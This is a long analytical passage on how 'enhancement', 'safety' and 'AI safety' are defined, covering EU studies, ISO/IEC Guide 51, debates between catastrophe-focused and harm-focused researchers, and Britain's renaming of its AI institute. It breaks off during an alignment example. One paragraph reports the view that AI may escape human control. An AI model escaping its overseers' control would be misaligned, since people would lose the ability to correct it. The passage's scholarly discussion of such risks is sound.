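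The study limits its definition to "science-based or technology-based" interventions partly in response to an argument made by some promoters of enhancement. They count chewing gum and schooling as enhancements, which makes a brain implant only the latest step in something people have always done. The study describes this as a rhetorical strategy that distracts critics from how radical some of the technologies are. The strategy resembles Stevenson's persuasive definitions, except that the promoters stretch the word to cover familiar things and let the approval of those things spread to the implant. The narrower definition prevents this, but it does not separate strong effects from weak ones, since the study cites evidence that caffeine can counter sleepiness better than newer drugs do. The definition also excludes coca leaves as a "natural" drug, so an official would have to decide how much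 processing turns a leaf into a technology.

The last phrase, "in the human body", excludes devices that surgeons have not implanted or firmly attached, a test that an official could easily apply. The authors then relax this rule for artificial limbs and other devices in almost constant use, which they regard as functional parts of the body, closer to enhancements than to ordinary tools. They think these devices deserve attention at least when they give users abilities that humans normally lack.

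### Six columns and a cleft lip

The study's chart sorts interventions into six columns, shown as rows below. The chart has no examples, so most of the examples below come from the discussion around it.

| Intervention | Classification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of a disease or injury that restores the earlier condition | Not an enhancement | Setting a broken arm |
| Treatment of a disease or injury with effects, intended or not, that go beyond restoration | Therapeutic enhancement | Artificial legs that let a runner beat people with natural legs |
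| Changing a congenital characteristic that is "deemed a disease", or that causes one or may do so | Therapeutic enhancement | Treating retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease |
| Changing a congenital characteristic that is "perceived as undesirable" | Non-therapeutic enhancement | Cosmetic surgery for someone whose looks have departed from ideals of beauty since birth |
| Using medical methods for a purely non-therapeutic purpose | Non-therapeutic enhancement | A healthy student taking Ritalin to concentrate |
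| Using non-medical methods for any enhancement | Non-therapeutic enhancement | A body modification by someone who is not a doctor |

The chart does not quite match the definition. An unintended effect can make a treatment an enhancement, although nobody aims at an unintended effect.

The baseline is the patient's own earlier condition, so no comparison with other people is needed. An intervention can therefore be an enhancement even if it leaves the patient well below average.

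The study illustrates its definition with a cleft lip, a gap in the upper lip that some babies are born with. Suppose a surgeon repairs the lips of a man injured in a car crash and a baby with a cleft, and both end up with ordinary lips. The man's operation is not an enhancement, because it restores his earlier condition. The study counts the baby's operation as an enhancement because she never had an ordinary lip to restore. It argues that any other answer would ignore the improvement and would treat a characteristic she was born with as though a disease or injury had caused it.

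Many parents would find it odd to call a baby's cleft lip operation an enhancement, and an insurer might see the word as a reason not to pay. The study responds that a health system can still classify an enhancement as therapeutic and cover it, but it does not say whether this operation is therapeutic. The operation is a therapeutic enhancement if a cleft lip is "deemed a disease", and a non-therapeutic one if it is merely "perceived as undesirable". Neither phrase specifies who makes that judgment. The classification therefore depends on somebody's notion of normalcy, although the study insists that the concept of enhancement should not depend on "any predefined notion of normalcy".

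Even if the chart only reports opinions about what counts as a disease, an official has to know whose opinions to use. If the chart named the doctors, or an official list of diseases, she could find out what they say without having to agree. Instead, the study describes a "complex interplay" of medical definitions, law, social perceptions and the views of the people involved, and concedes that the line is often highly arbitrary. When a medical manual and the parents disagree, the official has to choose between them.

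The 2009 study also needs the idea of disease to explain what restoration is. A face-lift returns a face to an earlier condition, but the study calls it a non-therapeutic enhancement because age rather than disease changed the face, while treatment for Alzheimer's disease is clearly therapeutic. The study adds that people may one day classify technologies that give the old the physical performance of the young as therapeutic. That would require a change of opinion about which kinds of decline medicine should treat, not a new discovery about ageing bodies.

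Much of the older distinction survives in the case of the two short boys. If Nate was born with his hormone deficiency, the chart classifies the injections as a therapeutic enhancement for him and a non-therapeutic enhancement for Carl. Anyone who objected to treating the boys differently could make the same objection again.

### What SIENNA changed in 2018

The study recommended that the Parliament or the European Commission set up a temporary body to work out a normative framework for enhancement. In 2013 the Conference of European Churches, an association of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, published *Human Enhancement*, a volume edited by Theo Boer and Richard Fischer. Coenen reports there that a member of the Parliament had asked the Commission a written question about enhancement, and that the Commission had funded more than a dozen research projects on the ethical, legal and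 social aspects of enhancement. But European policymakers had not taken a political position on it.

SIENNA, a research project that the European Union (EU) funded to study the ethics of new technologies, later adopted the Parliament study's definition almost word for word to set the scope of its work on enhancement. Jensen, Nagel and colleagues (2018), in *State-of-the-art Review*, changed "in the human body" to "in or on the human body" to include wearable devices that a person can easily take off, and dropped "individual" to allow for technologies that might alter the abilities of the whole species.

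The change from "in" to "in or on" creates new borderline cases. Jensen and colleagues exclude smart thermostats, which may make people more productive but rarely or never act on their bodies. Daily use of a software assistant might count, depending partly on whether it changes something in the user's body. Jensen and colleagues expect to revise the definition if someone builds an AI system that enhances people who don't directly interact with it.

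The SIENNA project considered definitions based on well-being and on normal function and adopted neither. The first would have required it to say what well-being is, which was not among its objectives. Normal function raised the same problem, and the project added that colour-blind people who perform as well as anyone else may object to being classed as less than normal. These are reasons to avoid a difficult task, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. SIENNA's definition still includes the word "improving", so somebody has to say what counts as an improvement.

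The researchers considered three ways to distinguish enhancement from ordinary medicine. They rejected the line between normal and better than normal because it implies that some people are abnormal. They rejected the line between natural and artificial because it is unclear where a mixture of natural ingredients belongs if scientists discovered its effect by experiment. They chose the line between treatment and enhancement. An intervention is a treatment if it returns people's capabilities to what they were before "some malady", and an enhancement if it raises them beyond what they have previously been. This distinction still depends on what counts as a disease. Jensen and colleagues concede that it gives seemingly arbitrary results for short children with and without a hormone deficiency, but they kept it because it offers a straightforward way to make policy decisions.

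SIENNA also borrowed the Parliament study's three categories but applied them differently. In the 2009 chart, a student who takes modafinil to study is using a medical method for a non-therapeutic enhancement. SIENNA calls the same act a therapeutic enhancement because the drug can treat narcolepsy, regardless of why the student takes it. SIENNA considers an enhancement non-therapeutic only if the intervention has no compelling therapeutic potential. Its examples are a speculative way of seeing clearly in the dark and the engineering of "designer babies".

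A regulator can draw up a list if it classifies drugs regardless of their use. But the list would not distinguish the student from a patient with narcolepsy, which was the distinction most people wanted. A drug could also change category because a doctor found a disease it could treat, even if healthy people kept using it in the same way.

The definition is also hard to apply to food. Nutrition is a science, manufacturers process most food with technology, and food enters the body. Producers in many countries add iodine to salt, which may have helped to raise IQ scores, so the definition, read literally, seems to include iodized salt. In a footnote, Jensen and colleagues consider the case and exclude it because "it doesn't seem quite right" to put food technologies alongside brain implants.

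They may be right, but the footnote gives no criterion that someone with different intuitions could apply. SIENNA left out "low-tech" enhancements, such as schooling, dancing and good nutrition, partly because people may judge them differently from high-tech ones and because the benefits of many of them are well known and uncontroversial. This suggests that "enhancement" in the footnote partly means an improvement that people still argue about, so something could stop being an enhancement just because everyone got used to it.

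SIENNA aimed to produce an ethical framework for developing and using such technologies, and its research ethics guidance followed in 2021. An imprecise definition matters less in guidance than it would in a ban, since researchers whose work is mistakenly included may only have to answer some extra questions.

### The churches' dispute over normative definitions

The churches' 2013 volume already included a debate about whether a definition of enhancement can avoid value judgements. Boer (2013), in *Reflections on Enhancement and Enchantment*, says that any definition of the term contains evaluative notions, so the term has a prescriptive function as well as a referential one, which is to describe facts. He thinks names such as "genetic modification" do not have this disadvantage. Much of what he calls prescriptive is only evaluative, since calling a drug an enhancement doesn't tell anyone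 to take it.

Boer also compares several published definitions and dismisses the broadest as useless because they would cover sunglasses and thermal underwear. The definitions differ even on whether cleft lip surgery, which nobody opposes, counts as enhancement.

| Definition, in brief | Baseline | Is repairing a cleft lip an enhancement? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement beyond what good health requires (usual in bioethics) | Good health | Only if the baby is already healthy |
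| Biomedical technology for goals other than treating or preventing disease (quoted by Boer) | Disease | Only if a cleft lip is not a disease |
| Changes beyond what people now regard as normal (the churches' working group, 2009) | Current ideas of what is normal | No |
| Improved individual performance through intervention in the body (Coenen and colleagues) | The person's earlier condition | Yes |
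| Improved performance through intervention in or on the body (Jensen and colleagues) | The person's earlier capabilities | Probably |

People can agree about the lip and the surgery and still give different answers because they disagree about the baseline. Each baseline suits a different purpose. An insurer may want to know whether the baby is ill, while a disability campaigner may object to anyone calling her abnormal.

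Peter Dabrock, a German theologian, argues in the volume that the definition published in 2009 by the churches' own working group is so broad that it could cover anything from coffee to brain implants. The group had promised to judge technologies case by case, but he thinks its distinctions showed that it was comfortable with external, temporary, small and medical measures and suspicious of internal, permanent, radical and non-medical ones. Boer summarizes the complaint as a worry that debatable normative assumptions may be "smuggled in" with the definition.

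Dabrock's best example asks whether a pill that briefly lightens someone's mood is likely to affect the development of their personality more than the trauma of abuse. The pill acts inside the body and the abuser acts from outside, but the abuse may do far more lasting damage. If so, whether something acts in the body is a poor guide to how deeply it changes a person. Dabrock did not direct this argument at the Parliament study, but it applies there too if a regulator treats the study's phrase "in the human body" as a sign of danger. The study used the phrase mainly to keep its subject manageable.

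He also suspects that people fear some technologies only because they are new. His example is a medieval wizard in a 1970s British television series who mistakes a telephone receiver for a magic bone. The wizard would see most people alive today as giant enhancers. The example fairly illustrates a problem with definitions that compare an intervention with what people "today" regard as normal, because that baseline moves as people get used to new technologies.

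Coenen and the ethicist Ruud ter Meulen reply that policy needs such distinctions. In his chapter of the volume, Coenen criticizes the strict division between therapy and enhancement because it often depends on questionable ideas of health and disability. He still separates therapeutic from non-therapeutic interventions, because someone has to decide what health insurance will pay for. Ter Meulen disagrees with the philosopher John Harris, who would drop the distinction and consider only benefits and harms. Ter Meulen says that without the distinction, governments would find it very hard to develop any policy on enhancement, including rules on who should pay for it. He reports that under European rules a doctor may prescribe a drug off-label only for a therapeutic purpose. Doctors therefore need to know what "therapeutic" means, because one who gives modafinil to an overworked colleague with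 no sleep disorder risks civil and criminal liability.

These arguments show that policymakers need a line, but not that it has to follow the boundary of therapy. An insurer could base coverage on how much a service relieves suffering and what it costs, as Massachusetts partly does in its definition of medical necessity. The arguments also don't address Dabrock's objection to assumptions that nobody has stated or defended. A legislature could meet much of that objection by making a normative choice, as Coenen and ter Meulen want, and explaining it in the text. The Parliament study explains its four requirements but not its use of the word "deemed".

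Donald Bruce, who drafted the working group's paper, defends its appeal to what is normal, arguing in the volume that enhancement is meaningless without some concept of normality to improve on. This seems too strong, because the Parliament study uses a person's own earlier condition as its baseline. Bruce also describes a card game in which members of the public discussed eight real or possible enhancements. They had little difficulty separating interventions that restore people from those that take them beyond a norm, and they mostly preferred the restorative ones. Philosophers may therefore have exaggerated the difficulty of drawing this line.

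### Whether agreement makes the concept descriptive

In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) later tested for agreement of this kind by surveying 149 experts who worked on enhancement or emerging technologies. About 61 per cent were academics, 26 per cent came from the military and the rest came from governments and non-governmental organizations, so the results do not show what soldiers in general think.

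Each expert read eight short scenarios, each describing a medical or technical intervention. A computer assembled the scenarios at random from six features: the type of intervention, its physiological goal, how invasive it was, its health risks, its military purpose and whether doctors could reverse it. One scenario might describe a new drug that required no surgery, and another a mechanical exoskeleton that required major surgery. The experts said whether each scenario described "an enhancement technology" and whether the intervention was ethically acceptable. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the answers without asking the experts to define enhancement.

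The experts classified 69 per cent of the scenarios as enhancement technologies. The type of intervention had the largest effect on their answers. They classified nearly 85 per cent of the scenarios with an implanted brain-computer interface as enhancement technologies, but only 41 per cent of those with a fitness programme. The wording of the question may explain part of this gap, since a person could think that exercise enhances soldiers and still not call it a technology. The experts were also more likely to classify a scenario as an enhancement technology if it involved surgery, a military benefit or the goal of extending someone's abilities. Major health risks and irreversibility had no significant effect.

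The ethical answers mostly showed the opposite pattern. The experts found an intervention less acceptable if it involved a brain-computer interface, drugs or surgery. If it aimed to treat an injury, they found it more acceptable and were less likely to consider it an enhancement. Evans and colleagues stress that even the most contentious military enhancements scored near the midpoint of the scale, which they call "morally precarious" rather than impermissible.

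The researchers found broadly similar patterns across regions, professions, political views, genders and ages, and state that a consensus on what counts as enhancement "already exists". Later in the paper, they claim only more convergence than they had expected and say that they don't know the reasons behind the answers. The evidence supports this more cautious claim. Only about 20 respondents lived outside North America and Europe, so the survey could easily have missed real differences. It shows that groups respond to the same features in similar ways, but it hardly tests whether two people would classify the same case alike, because the 1,192 answers were spread over 864 possible scenarios, fewer than two per scenario on average.

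Even complete agreement would not show that the concept is descriptive, because people may agree when they share a value judgement. People all over the world may agree that torturing prisoners is cruel, for example, but "cruel" still condemns it. A better test would be to give committed supporters and opponents of enhancement identical scenarios and compare their answers. Political views and professions are only rough proxies for whether someone supports or opposes enhancement.

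The experts considered reversible interventions more ethical than irreversible ones, but reversibility made little difference to whether they classified an intervention as an enhancement. If they had used "enhancement" simply to mean an intervention they disliked, reversibility should have affected both answers. This suggests that their classification was descriptive and at least partly independent of their ethical verdict, as it can be with a thick concept.

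Evans and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on a definition from NATO, which covers interventions that let people operate "beyond normal human limits or abilities". Their data give little support for that threshold. The experts in their study were as likely to consider an intervention an enhancement when it took people beyond their own baseline as when it took them beyond what any human can do.

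## What "safe" means in engineering standards and in AI research

The usual difficulty with calling something "safe" is deciding how much risk is too much, because almost nothing is free of risk. Engineers have built that decision into their definition of the word. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies, publish Guide 51 for people who write technical standards. Its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

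The same text defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Guide separates "risk analysis" (identifying hazards and estimating the risk) from "risk evaluation" (determining whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level). An engineer who tests ladders can estimate how often people will fall off them without judging how many falls a country should tolerate. To call a ladder safe, she has to make that judgment or rely on someone else's.

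A tolerable risk is one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". The Guide also lists other ways to determine what is tolerable, such as balancing absolute safety against what is achievable, or considering whether a precaution is worth its cost. These methods can conflict, and the Guide has no rule for choosing between them. For example, a survey of society's values might find that people want no deaths from electric heaters, while a cost calculation allows a few. An IEC vocabulary entry with the same definition of safety adds only that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

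The answer also depends on who bears the risk. Drafters have to consider predictable misuse, as well as children, older people and others who may not understand a hazard. A heater with an exposed element might be tolerable in a workshop with trained staff but not in a nursery. The tolerable level also changes over time, since the Guide calls for a review when new technology makes improvements affordable. A car without airbags could therefore become unsafe in this sense even if the car itself hasn't changed.

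The value judgement was already in the first edition of the ISO/IEC Guide, which defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 text warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It recommends that drafters replace the word with the objective wherever they can, such as by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". A laboratory can measure slip resistance, and the name doesn't imply that customers cannot fall. The legal term "unsafe" could similarly have misled shoppers who read about Red No. 3.

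### Two regulators and one chlorine tank

Suppose a water company wants to store chlorine beside a town of 20,000 people. Engineers estimate that the chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000 each year, that a leak would kill 1,000 residents, and that every resident is equally likely to be killed. Two regulators accept these figures.

One regulator limits each resident's annual chance of being killed by such a tank to 1 in a million. She multiplies the probability of a leak by the share of the town that would die:

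(1 / 100,000) × (1,000 / 20,000) = 1 / 2,000,000.

The risk is half her limit, so she declares the tank safe. Her colleague in a neighbouring country applies a rule that no site may have more than a 1 in a million chance per year of killing 100 or more people at once. The leak is ten times more likely than that, so he declares the tank unsafe.

Better measurements would not settle their disagreement, because she is protecting each resident and he is protecting the town from a catastrophe. Engineers call the first concern individual risk and the second societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of such risks. In Starr's example, a society that thinks in terms of individuals considers it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people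 to be disabled for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which he took to be about the risk people accept in ordinary life. The chlorine tank's individual risk is 1/200 of that limit.

A regulator may also consider how many people a hazard reaches. Billarand (2022) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose targets for individual risk vary with the number of people exposed to a carcinogen. A level of individual risk that would probably harm nobody in one factory could cause hundreds of cancers across a country, so an official could tolerate it in the factory but refuse it in food sold nationwide.

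### Möller and Hansson on safety as a thick concept

In the chlorine example, all the value choices come after the estimate. The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson have argued, separately and together, that safety involves more than a low estimate of risk. In *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), Möller treats safety and risk as thick concepts and criticizes the view that such concepts consist of a factual description with an evaluation added. He argues that risk cannot be reduced to natural measures such as probability and harm, because uncertainty, the distribution of harm and the choice of which harms to count all involve value judgments.

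Uncertainty matters because two equal estimates can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose two kinds of lift each have an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fault per year. One estimate comes from decades of records on thousands of lifts, and the other comes from a computer model of a design that nobody has built. Most people would call the first lift safer. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, argues that some common engineering principles make sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. For example, an engineer who designs a bridge to carry twice the expected load is also guarding against mistakes in her own calculations.

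Road safety illustrates the other two. Steel cables along a road may save many drivers from going over the edge but make crashes much more dangerous for motorcyclists. Total deaths might fall, but the road is not obviously safer if one group now bears much more of the risk. An analyst comparing driving with flying must also decide whether to count people who crash their cars on purpose. Including them makes driving look more dangerous, although their deaths are weak evidence of the danger to someone driving to work.

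Möller therefore rejects the common argument that the public should follow experts' advice on an activity whenever the experts know its risks best. One reason is that experts may have the best available estimate and still be very unsure of it, and they cannot determine how much uncertainty to accept from their knowledge of the risk alone.

These arguments show that an estimate of risk can contain value choices, as the counts of rat tumours did in Douglas's dioxin case. Guide 51's division is still useful. A road agency can announce that it will report motorcyclists' deaths separately and leave out suicides, and two analysts who disagree about cable barriers could then produce the same figures. Möller would probably reply that no list of such rules captures what people mean by "safe". He may be right about the ordinary word, but a standard only needs a meaning that its users can apply.

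Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) studied everyday language in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* and found that people seldom use "risk" numerically and often use "safe" in comparisons, as in "safer than the old one". They take this as evidence against treating safety as all or nothing. But officials usually have to either grant or refuse a licence, so they must turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no decision.

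### The concept AI researchers profess and the one they apply

"AI safety" is mainly the name of a research field, and arguments about its meaning are about which harms the field should study. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this definition, work on biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as work on keeping control of a superhuman machine.

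They think many researchers would accept this definition but not follow it. They explain this using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's "manifest" concept, which its members believe they use, and its "operative" concept, which actually determines how they apply a word. For example, a landlord may sincerely believe that he accepts any reliable tenant while turning away every family with children. His manifest concept of an acceptable tenant is "reliable", but his operative concept is "reliable and childless".

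For the manifest concept, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite broad definitions by researchers and public bodies. The US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Wikipedia's article on AI safety mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. Some of their examples are narrower than they suggest. An influential 2016 paper and a definition by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, both refer to "unintended" behaviour, which would exclude the deliberate use of a working system to defraud people.

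They call the concept used in practice the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. Wikipedia's article lists existential risks as a particular concern. A 2024 study of the field's culture by Ahmed and colleagues described its members as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". A 2021 agenda by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, says it exists mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest danger civilization has ever faced.

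This is good evidence that many prominent people emphasize catastrophe. But most of it is what they write about their field, and an operative concept is the one people apply in practice. Data on which papers conferences accept, or which projects funders support, would test the claim more directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote the researcher Richard Ngo on "AGI safety", the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can). They take the phrase to mean the whole field, but it could also describe one part of it.

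Some researchers restrict AI safety in a different way, by treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this Engineering Conception adds something new only if it requires engineering methods, since otherwise it just means reducing harm. But that requirement would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the training of large models.

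The Safety Conception also has limits, since it leaves out research on whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm make certain decisions, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that safety researchers generally assume that an outcome is harmful and measurable, while work on whether these assumptions hold often belongs to other fields. Deciding what counts as "harm" therefore involves much of the value judgement. Two researchers could agree that a chatbot criticizes the government but disagree about whether this is a harm. Chinese rules on chatbot output treat some political content as a safety problem.

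### Choosing the best concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose what "AI safety" should mean rather than report what it already means. Their method is conceptual engineering, which the philosopher Herman Cappelen describes as "assessing and improving our representational devices". Conceptual engineers ask which concept it would be best to have, so they must first say what the concept is for. For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

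The second purpose makes their argument openly normative. They argue that the boundaries of a field indirectly affect how much harm occurs, by influencing which projects receive money and which experts governments consult. Their proposal also passes Aberdein's test for persuasive definitions, because a reader who rejects their purposes can see exactly where to disagree.

They have a strong case on explanation. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods seldom depend on whether the harm is catastrophic. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition of the field that covered bomb-making instructions but not hate speech would separate two effects of one cause. If the definition were any broader than harm reduction, they doubt that the work in the field would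 have anything in common.

To address the second purpose, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they can be expected to prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first will prevent more harm than the others because it has no reason to pass over a useful project. They also worry that researchers in the second community would have to present experiments on current models as lessons about future ones, which would favour people already concerned about future catastrophes. Companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of their present products.

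They think research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders should support work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

### The case for a narrower field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority in a broader field. They suspect that this work does not prevent more harm than other work, but if it does, a community that ranks projects by harm prevented will still put it first.

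*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the disagreement between people stereotyped as "Ethics" and those stereotyped as "Alignment", while warning that real opinions overlap and that there are more than two camps. It suggests that one root of the disagreement is how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. People in the Alignment camp consider this a serious possibility, note that nobody has a method for ensuring that a powerful system's goals suit humanity, and compare focusing on today's algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

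If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is 8 lives. Someone who accepts the first figure will rank almost any promising work on preventing extinction above work on biased hiring, while someone who accepts the second probably won't. Under the Safety Conception, both should rank projects by expected harm, but it doesn't specify which probability to use or how to compare a death with an unfairly lost job.

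Defenders of a narrower field can also object that the comparison between the imagined communities is unrealistic, because it assumes that the first community ranks projects correctly, whereas a real committee has to guess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. A committee that considered all harms together might therefore keep choosing projects with measurable results, even when work on future systems was worth more. A separate field with its own funds would protect that work, much as a university protects basic research by not making it compete with consultancy. This objection doesn't show that the narrow field should have exclusive use of the name "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people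 it affects.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would also narrow the field, by limiting AI safety to unintended harm. They assign deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations to AI security. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic and still be easy to hack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver notices accidental errors. This won't stop an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues argue that confusing the two problems leads people to choose the wrong tools.

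Intent is a better candidate than seriousness for a descriptive criterion, since people who disagree about how bad an outcome is can often agree that someone caused it deliberately. But the division fits some kinds of misuse badly. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a convincing letter from a bank, the harm is not accidental, but he has not attacked the system either. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is difficult to classify, and note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes malicious use under safety. Their own definition of safety covers both bias and threats to human existence, so it does not support limiting the field to catastrophes.

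### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism". The term means keeping the established vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. They are mainly concerned about military AI, where officials may see a familiar term and assume that a system has met the engineering standard it usually implies.

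In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The safety threshold is set first, and the safety case is meant to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order, because it refers to a "robustness target" that the company sets on the basis of a safety case. They also criticize safety cases built around claims such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which leave undefined both what counts as a catastrophe and how low its probability must be.

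Engineers often state such limits in numbers. At "safety integrity level" 2, a protective device may fail between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the times it is needed, and at level 4 between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. An emergency valve needed 10,000 times would fail between 10 and 100 times at level 2, but no more than about once at level 4. An inspector could use these figures without having to decide how many failures are acceptable. They argue that "red-teaming" has also changed its meaning. In cybersecurity, it tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a staged attack, but AI developers use the word for probing a model for harmful outputs.

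They also object to equating safety with "alignment", in the sense of making a system pursue the goals people intend. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. Because safety depends on context, they think nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in general, just as aviation authorities have no single test for every kind of vehicle.

The dispute about words reflects a deeper one about who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should decide what to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, since no government has agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable and the companies write their own thresholds. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because a company that does both for its own product has an obvious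 interest in judging it safe.

But they may describe traditional engineering too favourably. Guide 51 allows a standard to let manufacturers assess the risk from hazards they identify and decide whether that risk is tolerable. The Guide needed approval from 75 per cent of the national standards bodies that voted, but not from any parliament. Engineers have been making such decisions for longer and have more precise terms for them, but elected representatives have not made all of these decisions.

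Khlaaf and Myers West share Harding and Kirk-Giannini's impatience with the focus on existential risk, but they want AI developers to return to engineering methods that Harding and Kirk-Giannini refuse to require for work to count as AI safety research. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a field can include many kinds of research while holding claims about particular systems to strict standards. A philosopher can contribute to AI safety without using a fault tree, but a company that tells an army its targeting software is safe should be able to state what use it is safe for, what level of risk remains and who decided that this risk was acceptable.

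### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the new name as part of strengthening protection against national security risks and crime, and announced a team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a government statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks".

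Ministers and critics disagreed about whether anything had changed. According to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying that the government had "explicitly cut" bias from the remit after committing to tackle such harms through the old institute. Both sides could be partly right. If the institute's scientists had done little research on bias, their work might have stayed much the same, but anyone who wanted the institute to take up bias could no longer argue that it fell under "safety".

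The word "serious" does not explain which risks the government chose. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A biological weapon could kill thousands of people, while a typical fraud costs its victim money. A biased hiring or policing system can also do lasting damage to many people. The risks on Kyle's list are all crimes or threats to the state. A government may reasonably give such risks to a specialist body, but calling them "the most serious" presents a decision about priorities as if it were a measurement.

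The new name did not follow Lin and colleagues' distinction either. They use "security" for defending AI systems against attack, while most of Kyle's examples involve people using AI to attack others. The institute also remained concerned with unintended harm. In a written statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited the *International AI Safety Report* on risks that may come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The remit could therefore still cover research on losing control of AI, but not research on discrimination.

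The engineers' definition might not have protected the second researcher. Guide 51 counts only damage to health, property or the environment as harm, so a woman who loses a job offer because of biased software has not been harmed under this definition unless the loss damages her health or property. Her case would count under the Safety Conception. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raised a different concern, that the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science organization signalled a turn towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

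By June 2026 the AI Security Institute belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. On its government web page, the institute described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That description could cover both biased software and biological weapons, and it does not mention that the government had ruled out a focus on bias.

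## What an AI system is "aligned" with

Khlaaf and Myers West object to equating safety with alignment, but they assume that an aligned system is one that matches its makers' intentions, and many researchers mean something else. "Aligned" expresses a relation, as "parallel" does, and nobody can check whether a line is parallel without knowing which line to compare it with. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) draw from this two questions that anyone making a claim about alignment has to answer: what has to match, and what does it have to match?

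People often leave out both answers and just call a model "aligned". This makes alignment sound like honesty, a good quality that a system has or lacks on its own.

### One request and several targets

Suppose Anna, who owns a bakery, asks an AI assistant to write a post for her town's online forum. The post should tell readers that Mr Bell, who runs the bakery across the road, went to prison for theft twenty years ago. This is true, the court records are public, and publishing such facts is legal in Anna's country. Bell has stayed out of trouble since, and the post will probably ruin his business.

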